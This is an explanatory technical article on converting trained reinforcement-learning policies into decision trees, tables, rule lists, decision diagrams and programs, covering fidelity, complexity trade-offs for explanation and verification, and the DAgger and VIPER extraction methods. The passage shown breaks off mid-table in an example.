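# Compiling a trained policy into a tree, table or program

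## What it means to compile a policy, and for whom it is done

Compiling a policy means converting a trained decision rule into another form that behaves the same way, or nearly so. The rule usually starts as a neural network and becomes a decision tree, a lookup table, a state machine or program code. Engineers do this when the network is too slow or too large for the hardware that must run it, when a person needs to check what the policy will do, or when someone wants a mathematical proof that it will never do a particular thing.

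The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by trial and reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes this as a loop between an agent, which acts, and an environment, which responds. The state is the situation at one moment, such as the position and speed of a cart on a track. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as pushing the cart left or right. A policy is the rule that gives an action for each state. Often the agent has only a partial or noisy view of the state, so the policy must choose actions from observations instead.

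After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well that step went. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the total reward over the episode. (Murphy, like most textbook authors, shrinks later rewards by a discount factor. For episodes of fixed, known length the factor can be 1, which leaves the plain total.) The Q-function is a finer measure. Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it in two parts:

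Q(s, a) = reward for a in s + expected sum of all later rewards under the policy

Suppose Q is 10 for pushing left and 9.9 for pushing right. Pushing right by mistake then lowers the expected return by only 0.1. If the two values are 10 and 0, the same mistake lowers the return by 10.

A neural network policy computes its action from the state, which it receives as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list by a grid of learned numbers, called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces a score for each action, and the policy takes the action with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the return is high. Even a tiny network is hard to follow by hand. An explainer from Georgia Tech uses the example of cart-pole, a standard test problem in which a cart moves left and right to keep a hinged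 pole upright. To find out what a small network would do in one state, a person has to do four matrix multiplications, save the results, do two more and compare the two final numbers.

### Learning in one form, using another

People compile a policy because the form that is easiest to learn may not be the easiest to run, read or prove things about. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, compared this to insects, which have a larval form suited to feeding and a quite different adult form suited to travel and reproduction. They also explained that the idea took time to catch on because people tend to identify what a model has learned with its weights, which makes it hard to see how the form could change while the knowledge stays the same. If the knowledge is the mapping from inputs to outputs, the weights are only one way to represent it.

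Good experimental evidence supports this. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014), Ba and Caruana trained a network with a single hidden layer on a speech recognition task, and it got 23.1% of the speech sounds wrong. They then trained a network of about the same size to imitate the combined outputs of nine deeper networks. Its error was 21.6%, slightly lower than the 21.9% of a three-layer network with as many parameters. The shallow form could therefore represent the better function, but training on the original data had failed to find it.

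Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, found something similar for policies that play Atari games. Networks with a fifteenth of the parameters scored about as well as the originals when trained to imitate them, but a small network that learns the games from scratch does considerably worse. Rusu and colleagues suggest that a network needs the extra capacity during learning because it has to represent a series of policies, one after another, while the finished policy is only the last of them.

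Both experiments go from one network to another, and converting a network into a tree is a bigger change. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses an algorithm called VIPER to extract trees from a trained network. These trees performed as well as the network on cart-pole and on two versions of the game Pong, whereas an existing method for learning tree policies directly failed even on cart-pole. Those are small problems, though, and the trees received named quantities such as the ball's position instead of raw pixels.

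A compiler translates a program into machine code once, and the machine code can then run any number of times. Compiling a policy likewise takes work up front so that each later decision needs less compute. If the conversion uses C units of compute and each later decision uses c fewer units, the savings equal the compute spent on conversion after C/c decisions. A controller that acts ten times a second makes a million decisions in little more than a day. An older field called knowledge compilation makes the same trade-off for logical formulas, and *Auto* (2026) proposes it for language-model agents that make the same routing decision thousands of times a day.

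### One policy written four ways

For example, a cart on a track might have a position x and a velocity v that are whole numbers from −2 to 2, with positive numbers meaning "to the right". The policy pushes the cart left if 2x + v is above 0 and right otherwise. Written this way, the policy is a formula, and each decision takes one multiplication, one addition and one comparison.

There are only 25 states, so a table can hold the whole policy, with L for left and R for right:

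| | v = −2 | v = −1 | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | L | L | L | L | L |
| x = 1 | R | L | L | L | L |
| x = 0 | R | R | R | L | L |
| x = −1 | R | R | R | R | R |
| x = −2 | R | R | R | R | R |

Now a decision needs no arithmetic on x and v at all, only a lookup. A decision tree that tests one variable at a time gives the same 25 actions with six leaves, the end points at which the tree assigns an action:

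```
x < 0.5?
  yes: x < -0.5?
         yes: push right
         no:  v > 0.5?
                yes: push left
                no:  push right
  no:  x > 1.5?
         yes: push left
         no:  v > -1.5?
                yes: push left
                no:  push right
```

No tree of this kind can reproduce the table with fewer leaves. Each leaf covers a rectangle of the table. The action is left in states (x, v) = (0, 1), (1, −1) and (2, −2), but any rectangle that contains two of them also contains a state where the action is right. The same is true with the actions swapped for (−1, 2), (0, 0) and (1, −2), so the tree needs at least three leaves for each action. The boundary between left and right slopes, and a tree with only horizontal and vertical cuts has to follow it in steps.

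If the tree can use a slanted split, which tests a weighted sum of variables, it doesn't need the staircase. The single test "2x + v > 0?" with two leaves represents the whole policy.

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) gives a larger example of how much the permitted tests matter. It uses Storm, a program that computes policies for systems involving chance, on a game about picking fruit. The ordinary conversion gave a tree 15 layers deep. Once the search could test which type of fruit had the most left, it found a small tree within a minute. The new tests alone were not enough, because Storm had chosen arbitrarily between equally good actions and the search also had to be free to choose differently.

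All four versions of the cart policy agree on the 25 states. This makes the conversion exact, meaning that the result gives the same output as the source model (the original being converted) on every input in a stated domain. Outside that domain, the versions can differ. If the cart stops between the marks, at x = 0.4 with v = 0, the formula gives 0.8 and pushes left, the six-leaf tree pushes right, and the table has no entry.

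An approximate conversion gives up some agreement with the source model, usually to make the result smaller. The one-test tree "push left if x > 0.5, otherwise right" differs from the formula in three states: (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, −2). Its fidelity, the share of tested states in which it picks the same action as the source model, is 22 out of 25, or 88%. Fidelity doesn't measure how much reward those three mistakes lose, which has to be calculated from the Q-function.

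In practice, people often check exactness by testing. *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026) starts from a policy that is already a program, written in C for a survival game. It requires the original, a rule-based version and a specialised binary to pick the same action at every step over a large set of random starting points. Passing this test is strong evidence that the three versions behave the same on those runs, but they could still differ on a run that starts outside the set.

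### Who uses the result

Which of these forms is best? The question has no answer until one knows the consumer, that is, whatever uses the compiled policy next.

A runtime device needs a policy that fits in its memory and finishes in time. This need motivated work from early on. Bucila and colleagues (2006) wrote *Model compression* with handheld computers and hearing aids in mind. People don't have to be able to read a policy for a device to run it, so a table with a million entries works very well if the device has room to store it.

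An auditor has to understand the policy well enough to approve it or object to it, so the compiled version should have few parts, in terms the auditor already knows. Trees have a reputation for being easy to understand, perhaps more than they deserve. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) converts the networks that steer simulated grazing creatures, and notes that even a tree with five splits has to be traced path by path. One of its formulas amounts to "go where there is most grass, if there is more of it than your age", with age scaled to be comparable, which a reader can understand at once. The slanted split in the cart example is just as easy to understand for a reader who is comfortable with a weighted sum.

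A verifier is a program that searches for a proof covering all inputs, so it needs a policy whose structure its mathematics can handle. A tree divides the state space into regions with one fixed action each. If the physics of the system is also made of linear pieces, standard solvers can analyze the policy and the system together. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether people can read the tree. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) have about 1,800 internal nodes at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20. The paper lists the most frequent tests as an audit trail, which is a useful summary, but nobody will learn what the controller does by reading 1,800 tests.

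The same compiled form can sometimes serve both the people who inspect a policy and the software that runs it, though it would be unwise to count on this. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns a neural network that manages a mobile radio system into a table of IF-THEN rules, with one branch per candidate action. Operators can read the table line by line, and the control software runs it in a few comparisons.

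### Replacing the network or describing it

A compiled policy can either replace the source model, so that the tree runs instead of the network, or describe a source model that keeps running. People often confuse these two uses, which have different standards of success.

In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) extracted trees for users to study, while the original model would be the one deployed. Their seven-node tree for a cart-pole policy reduces to one rule, which is to push right exactly when the pole's velocity is at least −0.286 and its angle is at least −0.071. The rule is lopsided, and by watching the simulation they saw that the cart drifts left at the start of a run, so the policy had seen relatively little of the states in which the cart moves right. They learned this about the policy from a very crude copy, with an estimated reward of 152.3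 against the original's 200. A larger tree earned 190 and agreed with the original on 86.8% of test states, so even that tree misdescribes the policy in about one state in eight.

When the compiled policy replaces the original, disagreements between the two matter only to the extent that they lower the return or break a requirement. They can even help. Rusu and colleagues shrank Atari networks to a quarter of their size, and the smaller networks outscored the originals. When a tree is the replacement, a proof about the tree is also a proof about the policy that runs, at least within the model of the environment that the proof assumes. This is why the 2018 paper by Bastani and colleagues uses the tree as the controller.

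When the tree is meant to describe the network, every disagreement between them is an error, and a proof about the tree guarantees nothing about the network unless the conversion was exact. The 2017 paper relies on the tree being close enough to the network that the network's faults also appear in the tree. This is plausible for common faults, but a small tree fitted to typical states is likely to leave out a fault that appears only in rare situations.

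### Ancestry and names

The oldest strand is rule extraction, which aimed to describe what a trained network does. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a tree by querying a network as often as it needs to. On four classification problems, the trees agreed with their networks on 86% to 96% of test cases and were more accurate than trees grown from the data alone. Model compression followed ten years later, with the aim of replacing the original model. Bucila and colleagues compressed ensembles of hundreds or thousands of classifiers into small, fast models. Hinton and colleagues generalised the method and called it distillation. Rusu and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning, where a model's choices affect which inputs it receives next.

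"Policy compilation" is a loose, unsettled term for this work. Most of the literature calls it policy extraction, distillation or model extraction, and current papers still do. For example, *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) writes of "distilling" networks into decision-tree rules. Searching for "policy compilation" also turns up work on a different problem. In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), the policy is a written instruction for a car's voice assistant, for example that when the air conditioning goes on, it should close any window that is more than 20% open. A language model compiles the instruction by turning it into a check that software can execute.

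## Choosing the target representation

The formula, the table and the trees for the cart all give the same 25 actions, so we can't choose between them by fidelity. They differ in size and in which questions a person or program can answer from them quickly. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) proposes a way of choosing that carries over well to policies. The designer lists the questions that the person or program will need to answer and the changes they will need to make to the representation, then picks the most compact form that has fast algorithms for everything on the list.

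### The candidate forms

| Form | What it stores | How it gives an action | How it grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | One action per state or grid cell | Find the cell and read the entry | Each new variable multiplies the number of cells |
| Axis-aligned tree | One variable and one threshold per test, one action per leaf | Follow one path, with one comparison per test | With the number of rectangular regions |
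| Tree with slanted (oblique) splits | Several weights and a threshold per test, one action per leaf | Follow one path, with one weighted sum per test | Often fewer tests, but each is larger |
| Tree ensemble | Many trees, sometimes with a weight for each | Run every tree and take a vote | With the total size of the trees |
| Rule list | IF-THEN rules in a fixed order, and a default | Use the first rule that matches | With the number and length of the rules |
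| Binary decision diagram | Yes/no tests whose branches can rejoin | Follow one path | Anywhere from slowly to exponentially, depending on the order of the tests |
| State machine | A finite set of memory states, with rules for the action and the next memory state | Combine the observation with the current memory state, act, then update the memory | With the number of memory states times the number of cases in each |
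| Program | Tests, arithmetic and perhaps loops | Run the code | With the length of the code, which may have little to do with the number of states |

A controller's size can depend heavily on how it is represented. In *dtControl 2.0*, Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021) describe a cruise control that must never hit the car in front and should keep the gap small. As a lookup table, it takes 418 MB and has about 300,000 lines. A binary decision diagram needs 1,448 nodes, and an ordinary decision tree needs 987. When an expert supplied tests based on the equations of motion, a tree with 11 nodes was enough, with no loss of performance. That tree was so easy to follow that it led the researchers to a bug in the original model.

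The controller was also reduced to three nodes, which shows why size can't be the only criterion. The original listed every safe action in each state, while the three-node version kept only one. With that version, the car slows to its minimum speed and stays there. It never crashes, but it doesn't speed up to follow the car in front.

Trees aren't always the smallest representation. Ashok and colleagues also compared representations on 19 controllers from a standard set of verification problems. The tree was the smallest for most of them, but the decision diagram was smaller for three and the plain list of states for two. If every state has its own action, a tree needs a leaf for each state and has about twice as many nodes as the table has rows. At the other extreme, *1-2-3-Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives an example in which the single test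 "x > 0" replaces a table of 2k + 3 entries, for any k.

Finding the smallest tree is a hard problem, so most tools build one greedily, choosing at each step the test that best separates the actions. A more thorough search can find a smaller tree if a slightly worse policy is acceptable. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025, *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*) shrank a tree for a system with 1.5 million states by 90%, losing 1% of the best achievable performance.

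Slanted splits help when the policy depends on how two quantities compare. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) allowed splits to test the difference between two inputs, such as a player's current and previous position. With 64 nodes, these trees matched or beat the source networks on six of eight Atari games. Axis-aligned trees did far worse, even with many nodes. However, the slanted trees failed to control two simulated walking and hopping robots.

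Kohler and colleagues print each tree as a Python program, which an expert can edit. A program made only of nested if-statements is a tree in different notation, so every algorithm for trees still works on it. But if programs can contain unrestricted loops, no general algorithm can determine whether a given program will always produce an action.

A state machine is the natural choice when the right action depends on earlier observations. Its rules can be trees, as in *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (2024), which uses trees both to pick the action and to update the memory. According to the same paper, decision diagrams are harder to read than trees when the inputs are numbers, because the diagram has to break each number into bits. A test such as "distance below 10" then becomes a series of tests on binary digits.

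### What a compact form can lose

Darwiche and Marquis compare forms by their compactness and by the queries and operations they support in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, whereas an exponential algorithm's can double with each extra variable. They studied logical formulas, but a policy with yes/no inputs and two actions is a logical formula too.

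For example, a vehicle might have four obstacle sensors in two pairs, a with b and c with d. Each sensor reads 1 if it detects something and 0 otherwise. The vehicle brakes when both sensors in at least one pair read 1. As a rule list, the policy is:

```
IF a = 1 and b = 1 THEN brake
IF c = 1 and d = 1 THEN brake
OTHERWISE keep going
```

The same policy as a tree has seven leaves:

```
a = 1?
  yes: b = 1?
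         yes: brake
         no:  c = 1?
                yes: d = 1?
                       yes: brake
                       no:  keep going
                no:  keep going
  no:  c = 1?
         yes: d = 1?
                yes: brake
                no:  keep going
         no:  keep going
```

Counting the sensor readings that make the vehicle brake is easier on the tree than on the rule list. Each of the 16 possible readings ends at exactly one leaf of the tree, and the three "brake" leaves cover 4, 1 and 2 readings, for a total of 7. On the rule list, each of the two rules matches 4 readings, but adding them gives 8, because the reading with all four sensors at 1 matches both rules and is counted twice. With k rules, correcting for every possible overlap can mean going through 2^k − 1 combinations of rules. In this example the count for k pairs of sensors is simply 4^k − 3^k, because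 the pairs share no sensors. That formula does not extend to rule lists in general, and a polynomial-time algorithm for counting on all of them would prove that P = NP, which most theorists think is false.

The rule list is much smaller, however. For k pairs of sensors it needs k rules and a default, while any axis-aligned tree needs at least 2^k leaves just for "keep going". With 20 pairs, that means 20 rules and a default, compared with more than a million leaves. There are 2^k readings in which exactly one sensor in each pair reads 1, and the vehicle keeps going in all of them. Each of these readings needs its own leaf. Any two of them differ in both sensors of at least one pair, so if they ended at the same leaf, the path to it couldn't have tested either sensor. The leaf would then also cover a reading in which both of those sensors are 1, and in that case the vehicle has to brake.

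A binary decision diagram avoids this dilemma. The tree above tests c and d in two places, while a diagram stores those tests once and lets both branches lead to them, so it needs only four tests, or 2k for k pairs. Counting still works from the bottom up. The share of readings that lead to braking is 1/2 at the test of d, 1/4 at c, 5/8 at b and 7/16 at a, which matches the earlier count. But the diagram's size depends heavily on the order of the tests. If it tests the first sensor of every pair before the second sensor of any pair, it has to distinguish 2^k situations and becomes as unwieldy as the tree.

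Darwiche and Marquis worked out such trade-offs for more than a dozen forms and eight queries. Sets of AND-rules like the braking rules (disjunctive normal form, in logic) support three of the eight in polynomial time. One can efficiently check whether any input triggers a rule, for example, but not in general whether every input does. Ordered decision diagrams support all eight if they use the same fixed order of tests. An explicit list of every input that leads to the action, which is close to a lookup table, also supports all eight but is much less compact than the diagrams.

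A less compact form doesn't always support more queries. Rule sets of this kind are less compact than a more general form that lets ANDs and ORs nest, provided the parts of each AND share no variables, yet they support no additional queries. They do support one additional operation, which is combining two rule sets in polynomial time into one that triggers only when both do. This is impossible for the more general form unless P = NP. Researchers are still working out how the forms compare, and *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* (2025) partly settled an old question about which of two forms with fast counting is more compact.

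The operations matter when someone needs to change the compiled policy or combine it with another one. Fixing an input, for instance because a sensor has failed and always reads 0, is easy in every form on the map, but reversing a policy is easy only in some. Listing the situations in which the vehicle keeps going requires picking a sensor that reads 0 from each pair, so 20 braking rules become more than a million rules for not braking. Reversing a tree or diagram only requires swapping the labels at the end points.

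Darwiche and Marquis also separate forms that people can comfortably read and write from forms that are good to compute with. They found that the most powerful forms for computation are unsuitable for people to read or write, which is another reason not to expect one compiled policy to suit both an auditor and a verification tool.

### Explaining a single decision

Many of an auditor's questions are about a single decision, such as why the vehicle braked at a particular moment. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out how hard it is to compute answers to such questions for decision diagrams, linear models and neural networks, all with inputs of 0 or 1. The decision diagrams test each variable at most once on any path, and trees are the special case in which branches never rejoin. A linear model compares a weighted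 sum with a threshold, as the cart's rule 2x + v > 0 does. The neural networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative sums with zero.

Suppose all four sensors read 1 and the vehicle brakes. Barceló and colleagues' questions then look like this:

- **Smallest change:** How few readings would have to differ for the vehicle to keep going? The answer is two, one in each pair.
- **Sufficient reason:** Which readings guarantee braking whatever the others are? "a = 1 and b = 1" is a sufficient reason, and no single reading is enough, so it is also a smallest one.
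- **Counting:** If some readings are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to braking? With a = 1, the answer is 5 out of 8.

They also consider the easier task of checking a reason that someone has proposed. Their results are as follows:

| Question | Trees and decision diagrams | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
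| Check a proposed reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count the inputs that lead to an action | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The same is true of counterexamples for coNP-complete problems. Theorists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than both, and that #P-complete counting problems are harder still.

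The polynomial entries for trees come from simple procedures. One finds the smallest change that would alter the action. For each leaf with a different action, it counts how many readings would need to change to reach that leaf, then takes the lowest count. The other checks a proposed reason by crossing out every leaf that contradicts it and seeing whether all the remaining leaves have the same action.

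The smallest reason for a linear model's decision is easy to find because each input has a fixed weight. One can rank the inputs by how strongly their current values favour the decision, then keep the strongest until the others can no longer overturn it. In a tree, an input's importance depends on which branch the other inputs lead to, so no single ranking works. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest reason is NP-complete even for plain decision trees.

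Trees are therefore easy to explain for some questions but not for others. Kohler and colleagues overgeneralize when they cite this work as showing that trees can meet requests for explanations in polynomial time. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) doesn't support the general claim either. All nine of the queries it studies are tractable for trees, but finding the smallest sufficient reason isn't among them, and the paper's "minimum-cardinality explanation" is something different.

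An auditor can often settle for a reason from which no feature can be removed. Such a reason is easy to find on a tree by starting with all the features and dropping them one at a time, keeping any whose removal would break the guarantee. But the result may be much longer than necessary. *ExplAIner* (2026) describes trees in which one input has exactly two such reasons, one with n features and one with p. If n is 10 and p is 2, the procedure can return the ten-feature reason instead of the two-feature one.

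Some related questions are hard for trees too. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) found that listing every minimal answer to "why?" is typically intractable, while listing every answer to "why not?" is tractable. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), finding a reason that works in, say, 95% of cases is NP-hard on trees, even if the auditor only asks that nothing can be removed from the reason. The one-at-a-time procedure fails here because dropping an input can raise the percentage as well as lower it.

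Finding the smallest set of inputs that explains a decision is hardly a problem for a small controller. Cart-pole has four inputs, so there are only 16 sets to try, and ten inputs give 1,024. The search becomes difficult for policies with dozens of inputs whose decisions depend on many of them at once.

### Slanted splits, votes and rule lists

The good results for trees apply to trees that test one variable at a time. A tree with one slanted split, which tests a weighted sum of variables, is a linear model, so exact counting is #P-complete. With 0/1 inputs, even checking a reason becomes hard with two slanted splits. One split can require a weighted sum to be at least t and the next can require it to be at most t, and finding inputs whose sum is exactly t is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete. Checking is easier with continuous inputs because linear programming can check each leaf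 in polynomial time.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) showed that all four tasks in the table above become intractable for tree ensembles, even when the individual trees are tiny. Using fewer trees helps, because an algorithm can then go through every combination of one leaf per tree. With k trees of m leaves each, there are about m^k combinations. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million, which is manageable, but ten give 10^20. For a fixed number of trees, every task except finding the smallest sufficient reason can again be solved in polynomial time. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones.

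Finding how far an input can move before the decision changes is also easier for a single tree than for an ensemble. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gave a linear-time method for a single tree and noted that the problem is NP-complete for ensembles. One way around this is to train a restricted class of ensembles that can be checked in polynomial time, as in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023).

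Decisions made by rule lists are surprisingly hard to explain, given how easy people find the lists to read. A rule applies only if every earlier rule has failed, so its meaning depends on all the rules above it. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) proved in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* that even finding a reason from which nothing can be removed is computationally hard for rule lists, although it is easy for trees.

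These are worst-case results, and the problem is often easier in practice. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) uses SAT solvers, programs that search for assignments satisfying a logical formula. On realistic rule lists, the solvers were very efficient and could usually list every explanation. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) reports similar success for tree ensembles, but not for every family of models. A form with a hardness result may therefore still be usable, and it is worth testing on realistic examples before deciding whether to adopt it.

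Barceló and colleagues also caution that computational complexity is only a stand-in for what people find understandable. A reader can easily understand a ten-line rule list that is hard for an algorithm to analyze.

### Matching the form to the consumer

| Consumer | Typical question | Suitable forms | What the choice gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device with plenty of memory | What is the action in this state, within a fixed time? | Lookup table | Memory, which runs out quickly as variables are added |
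| Device with little memory | The same | Shallow tree, or a program of nested if-statements | Usually some agreement with the source model |
| Auditor who reads the whole policy | What does it do, and when? | Small tree with tests in the auditor's own terms, short rule list | Detail in rare situations; for rule lists, guaranteed fast explanations |
| Auditor who reviews single decisions | Why this action, and what would have changed it? | Axis-aligned tree, decision diagram | Compactness, and any guarantee of finding the smallest reason quickly |
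| Auditor who wants totals | In what share of states does it brake? | Axis-aligned tree, decision diagram, lookup table | The smaller size of rule lists and slanted splits |
| Verification tool | Can the system ever reach a forbidden state? | Axis-aligned or slanted tree, decision diagram | Often readability, since an accurate tree may be large |
| Engineer who will maintain the policy | What happens if this rule changes? | Program, small tree | Fast general-purpose analysis, if the program has loops |
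| Any of these, when the action depends on the past | What will it do after this sequence of events? | State machine with a tree for each rule | Simplicity, since every check must also cover the memory states |

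## Extracting a decision tree by imitating the network

A trained network can label a state with an action almost instantly, so it can supply as many training examples for a tree as anyone wants. Most methods for extracting trees use it this way, in a loop:

1. Run the network in the environment and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the action that the network picks there.
3. Fit a decision tree to the labelled states.
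4. Run the tree in the environment and record the states it visits.
5. Label these states with the network's actions too, and add them to the data.
6. Fit a new tree to all the data and return to step 4.
7. After a set number of rounds, test all the trees and keep the best one.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) named this loop DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Its experts were a person steering a kart in a racing game and a planning program playing Super Mario Bros. A network is a more convenient expert than a person because labelling another 10,000 states takes very little compute. Some networks output a probability for each action. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the label is then the most likely action, because DAgger needs one action per state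 to compare with.

### How CART fits the tree

For steps 3 and 6, most researchers use CART (Classification and Regression Trees), a method from 1984. CART starts with all the labelled states in one group. It tries every test that compares one variable with one threshold and keeps the test that best separates the actions. It then splits each of the two resulting groups the same way until every group has a single label or the tree reaches a size limit.

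To compare tests, CART needs a measure of how mixed a group is. The obvious one, the number of states whose label differs from the majority, can give every test the same score, as Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*. This happens with the 25-state cart policy from the first section. The test "x < 0.5?" puts 15 states on one side, 13 labelled "right" and 2 labelled "left". Whichever test splits that group next, "right" is still the majority in both new groups, so the count stays at two.

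A curved measure solves the problem. A common one is Gini impurity. Scaled by group size, it equals 2lr/n for a group of n states with l labelled "left" and r labelled "right", so it is zero when all the labels agree. The 15 states score 2 × 2 × 13 / 15, or about 3.5. The test "x < −0.5?" lowers the total to 2.4, while "v > 0.5?" lowers it only to 2.7, so CART picks "x < −0.5?". Repeating this process produces a tree with six leaves, the fewest possible for this policy with axis-aligned tests.

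CART never goes back to change an earlier test, so it can miss a much smaller tree that starts with a less promising split. When the actions are continuous, such as the torque on a robot's joint, each leaf stores a number and CART chooses tests that reduce the squared error.

### Why the network's own states are not enough

Steps 1 to 3 alone produce a tree, and stopping there is a shortcut called behaviour cloning. A good network visits mostly good states, so when the tree makes a mistake, it can land in a state unlike any in its training data, where it is more likely to make another.

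Ross and Bagnell had earlier worked out how bad this can get. Suppose an episode has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the tree picks the wrong action in a share ε of the states that the expert visits. The tree's total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. The bound grows with T² because the chance of having made a mistake by step t is up to about tε, and after a mistake every remaining step may go wrong. With 200 steps and one error per thousand states, the bound is 40. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the bound would be 0.2.

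In the kart experiment, Ross and colleagues found that a learner trained only on the person's laps kept falling off the track, however many laps it had. The laps were nearly all alike, and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, the learner stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the planning program always jumped well before an obstacle, so a learner that had run right up against one had no example to follow and often stayed stuck there.

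Trees also do worse when they are trained only on states the network visits. Li and colleagues tested this on the game Pong using VIPER, a refinement of DAgger that the next part describes, with trees limited to a size of 80. Standard VIPER scored 21, the maximum, while a version trained only on the network's states scored −7.6.

DAgger has a better guarantee. After enough rounds, at least one of its policies has an extra cost of at most about uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate on states that the learner visits. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. But when one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

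### VIPER: weighting states by what is at stake

DAgger counts every wrong action as one error, whether it costs a fraction of a point or the whole game. Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER, in their 2018 paper, to use the network's Q-function as well as its actions. Each state gets a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), with the minimum taken over all actions a

V(s) is the expected return if the network acts from s onwards, so the weight is how much return the worst action would lose. With Q-values of 10 and 9.9, as in the first section's example, the weight is 0.1, and with 10 and 0 it is 10. States with a large weight are the critical states, where a wrong action loses much of the remaining return.

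The algorithm runs for N rounds:

1. Run M episodes, using the network in the first round and the latest tree in every later round.
2. Label the visited states with the network's actions and add them to the data.
3. Draw a new training set from the data, picking each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a tree to this training set with CART.

VIPER returns whichever of the N trees does best in cross-validation. The resampling in step 3 lets VIPER use CART unchanged. A state with weight 10 appears on average 100 times as often as one with weight 0.1, so misclassifying it counts 100 times as much.

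Many networks have no Q-function, because algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) train the action probabilities directly. Bastani and colleagues then use the logarithm of each action's probability as its Q-value. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) uses the gap between the two highest-scoring actions, rather than the highest and lowest. If a network gives three actions probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, the first method gives a weight of 4.5 and the second 2.3. Both weights measure how strongly the network prefers its choice. They reflect how much the choice matters only if the probabilities follow the Q-values, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

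#### The lemma and the error bound

VIPER's theory rests on an exact formula for the return that a tree gives up:

return of network − return of tree = sum over t of the average of [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, the tree's action)]

Here sₜ is the state at step t when the tree is acting, and V and Q are the network's value functions over the remaining steps. The formula follows from considering a policy in which the tree acts for the first t steps and the network acts for the rest. This policy is the network when t = 0 and the tree when t = T. Raising t by one gives the tree one more decision and changes the expected return by exactly the term in brackets. Adding up all T changes gives the whole gap in expected return between the network and the tree.

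The formula holds for any policy, and it explains both parts of the method. It averages over the states that the tree visits, so the tree has to run during training, and it weights each mistake by how much return is lost, which makes Q-values useful.

From this, Bastani and colleagues derive a bound of Tε plus lower-order terms, compared with DAgger's uTε. In DAgger's bound, ε is the plain error rate, but in the new bound each error is multiplied by the weight of its state. This means u still counts, but only where the tree makes mistakes.

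For example, suppose an episode lasts 200 steps, and a wrong action can lose 200 points in a critical state but at most 1 point anywhere else. If a tree errs in 5% of the states it visits but never in a critical one, DAgger's bound on the loss is 200 × 200 × 0.05 = 2,000, which is useless because no policy can lose more than 200 points. The weighted bound is 200 × 0.05 × 1 = 10.

The guarantee doesn't cover trees, because it applies to a parent algorithm, Q-DAgger, with a learner whose loss function is convex, and CART is not such a learner. The theorem also requires the number of rounds to grow with the square of the episode length, but in practice 80 rounds of ten episodes were enough for Pong.

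#### A policy that agrees more and earns less

Bastani and colleagues also construct an example in which choosing a policy by its plain error rate gives the wrong one. For T = 30, it amounts to a corridor with positions from −9 to 9 and a start at 0. Going down from position −8 leads to a prize of 30. Position 9 has a slightly smaller prize, say 29.5, and position −9 is a dead end worth nothing. The best policy, which the expert follows, is to walk left to −8 and go down.

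Suppose that the compiled policy has to be either "always left" or "always right":

| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
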